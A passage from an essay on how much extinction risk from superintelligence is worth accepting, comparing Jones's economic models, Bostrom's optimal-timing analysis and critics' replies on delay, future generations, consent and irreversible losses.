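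A small change in the risk also matters. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all, whatever *γ* is. The break-even risk is 10%/6, or 1.7% a year. Jones writes that his values of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The 10% growth rate is also optimistic. LEAP's median expert expects 5% in rich countries under rapid progress, which would lower the break-even risk to 0.8% a year.

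Poorer people should also accept more risk than richer people. With *γ* at 2, *v* is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so that person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8%.

### How longer lives change the result

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI, and compares the whole future with and without AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and life expectancy may also double to 200.

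With *γ* at 2, the future is worth 325 units of utility without AI and 341.7 if AI speeds up growth. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If people also live to 200, the future with AI is worth 458 units and the limit rises to 29%.

| Highest acceptable risk | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
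| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the two more cautious coefficients, doubling the length of life matters far more than infinite wealth, because in this model extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances that would lengthen life.

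LEAP's experts forecast that life expectancy in the United States in 2100 will be 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress, far below 200. Putting those figures into Jones's formula, with growth of 5% instead of 2% and *γ* at 2, gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 9%. Even that is too high, because the formula assumes the gains begin immediately. On these assumptions, the risk is slightly too high to be worth taking for someone who shares the median ESPAI respondent's estimate of 10% and fears disempowerment as much as extinction.

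### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom has long argued that preventing human extinction should be a global priority, mainly for the sake of future generations. In his 2026 paper, he considers only what would be best for people alive now. He objects to comparing developing superintelligence with playing Russian roulette, because people can stay safe by not playing, whereas everyone now alive will die without better medicine. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

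He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, he supposes, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If the AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Risk aversion changes the higher figure surprisingly little. With *γ* at 0.26 it is still about 93%, if future years count as much as present ones.

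People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety. These are the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when all years of life count equally:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
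| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each percentage in the first column is the share of the remaining risk removed each year, so at 50%, a 20% risk falls to 10% after one year and 5% after two. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that further waiting is unnecessary.

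Bostrom says that his refinements do not overturn this pattern, but they can change individual results a lot. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If future years count for 3% less with each year of waiting, the best delay is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the best delay returns to zero, and adding risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years.

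In a more detailed version of the calculation, safety research goes fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can study the system itself. In many cases, the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

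### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that disclaimer insufficient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation now and putting off consideration of future generations. He worries that AI executives will use the calculation to justify racing ahead. He also thinks that most people would refuse to accept a high risk of extinction in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and that their preferences deserve respect.

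The researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the narrow view as a whole, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the exercise, and it means that the 97% figure is not a recommendation.

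Another reader points out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's basic formula gives the bad outcome a value of zero years. If some outcomes were worse than death, they would need negative values, and the acceptable risk would fall.

### The price of one year's delay

A simpler calculation compares the number of people who would die because of a year's delay with the number the delay would save. If AI would prevent *D* deaths a year and *N* people are alive, the two numbers are equal when the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *D*/*N*.

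About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk by

60 million / 8.3 billion = 0.72 percentage points.

If the risk starts at 10%, safety researchers would have to reduce it to about 9.3% in that year, a modest improvement. If it starts at 1%, they would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it.

Preventing every death at once is an extreme assumption. If AI prevented only the 1.15 million deaths a year that separate LEAP's rapid and slow forecasts for three infectious diseases, a one-year delay would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by 0.014 percentage points. The true figure should be higher, because this one leaves out cancer and heart disease. An intermediate assumption is that AI would postpone each year's 60 million deaths by ten years. A one-year delay would then lose 600 million years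 of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.3 billion people, or 332 billion years in total. To break even, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.18 points.

This calculation also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's timing model. He converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate more than 200 million people would die next year, over three times the real number. Death rates are low today because much of the world's population is young, and will rise as people age. His model therefore greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

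The difference is large. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*),

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the death rates before and after launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105, and Bostrom's death rates give a launch at 18.6%. With today's real death rate of 0.72%, the launch should wait until the risk is 5.8%. Starting from 20%, that takes almost 12 years instead of 8 months. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive would rise in the meantime.

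### Whether delay makes AI safer

All these calculations assume that the risk falls while people wait. Researchers could use the time to test systems, improve monitoring and learn from failures such as the July attack on Hugging Face. But nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the danger, and Bostrom's rates of 1% to 90% a year are illustrations.

Delay could also make things worse. Bostrom warns that work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) recounts that critics of a ban point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

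The break-even figures show how confident a supporter of delay has to be. If a year's delay has a 70% chance of cutting the risk by two percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by two, the expected cut is 0.8 points, which is barely enough to justify the delay if AI would prevent every death. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected cut is 0.4 points. That is too little if AI would prevent every death, but more than enough if AI would only postpone deaths by ten years.

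Mistakes that are hard to spot can also affect the results. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses and safety work to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had affected his results on pauses, and that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might otherwise have lived later. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a one-year delay that led to 60 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than six in a billion. Almost any delay that reduced the risk would then be worthwhile.

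People who reject this argument say that nobody is harmed by never being born. They can add that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number leads to absurd results elsewhere, such as a duty to avoid crossing the street in case doing so eventually causes a world war. Häggström sees merit in counting future people but considers it unnecessary, because a danger that could kill everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

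Someone could also give future people some weight without counting all 10¹⁶ of them. If they think the end of humanity would be twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the break-even cut falls from 0.72 to 0.36 points. In the LessWrong discussion, readers disagreed about how much ordinary people care about the distant future. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste decades or centuries ahead.

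Models that include the long-term future usually support more caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a benevolent planner facing an extinction risk that grows over time but stays very small. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove that risk, especially if the planner values the future almost as much as the present.

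Jones found that giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives, because every later generation benefits too. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91% with longer lives, but fell from 7% to 3% without them. However, Jones compared adopting AI now with never adopting it. If society can wait and adopt a safer system later, future generations lose little from the wait and gain a better chance of existing.

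### Benefits without the riskiest systems

The harm from delay also depends on which benefits people would have to give up. AI that diagnoses patients or designs drugs does not need to plan its own actions across the whole economy. If such tools could deliver half of the medical benefit, postponing only the most dangerous systems would lead to 30 million deaths a year instead of 60 million, and the break-even cut would fall to 0.36 points.

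Several readers of Bostrom's paper complained that it gives too little attention to other ways of living longer, such as biotechnology or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates before launch are already as low as they would be afterwards.

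He also notes that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. Curing ageing may need the kind of general research ability that makes AI dangerous, and Amodei certainly assumes something close to it in his compressed century. Safer tools are less likely to provide the more spectacular benefits, but there is a good case for pressing ahead with narrow medical AI either way.

### Consent

Surgeons ask patients before operating, but AI companies don't ask the people they put at risk. Häggström compares the companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver in his example asks the passengers first.

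Medical consent is hard to extend to eight billion people, because giving each of them a veto would block almost any large project. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, in which AI is central to election campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He later suggested that companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. They do not appear to have it in the United States, where 64% of people think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, according to polling cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*.

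But delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it. Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, and a healthy majority could outvote them. In response to the surgery objection, Bostrom says that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. He also doubts that a fully legitimate process will decide the matter.

Neither those who want to build human-level AI soon nor those who want to delay it can claim everyone's consent, so the decision has to be made without it. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company does, because voters can remove it and because it also answers to people who would die waiting for the technology's benefits. It still could not speak for people in other countries, who would share the risk.

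### Losses that cannot be undone

In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, because the survivors of a disaster that killed 10% could rebuild and avoid repeating the mistake. Counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

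Information is also more valuable when a loss can't be reversed. Suppose an AI would prevent every death if it didn't kill everyone, the chance that it would kill everyone is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a year of testing would show which. Launching now carries a 10% risk. If people wait a year and find that the risk is 1%, they lose 0.7% of the population to ordinary deaths and then take the 1% risk, so expected deaths total 1.7% of the population. If the risk is 19%, and another nine years of work would bring it down to 1%, the total is 8.2%. The average is 5%, half the expected deaths of launching now. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who reach the related conclusion that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if some of its harms are irreversible.

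A limit on acceptable risk also has to cover all attempts combined. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after a few dozen releases extinction would be more likely than survival.

The calculation already counts the 60 million deaths a year, which supporters of an early launch can point out are irreversible too. Their stronger argument is that a delay might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more years, each new group could postpone the launch again. A pause with a fixed end date would reduce that danger, but its supporters would have to accept that it might end before anyone had shown the system to be safe.
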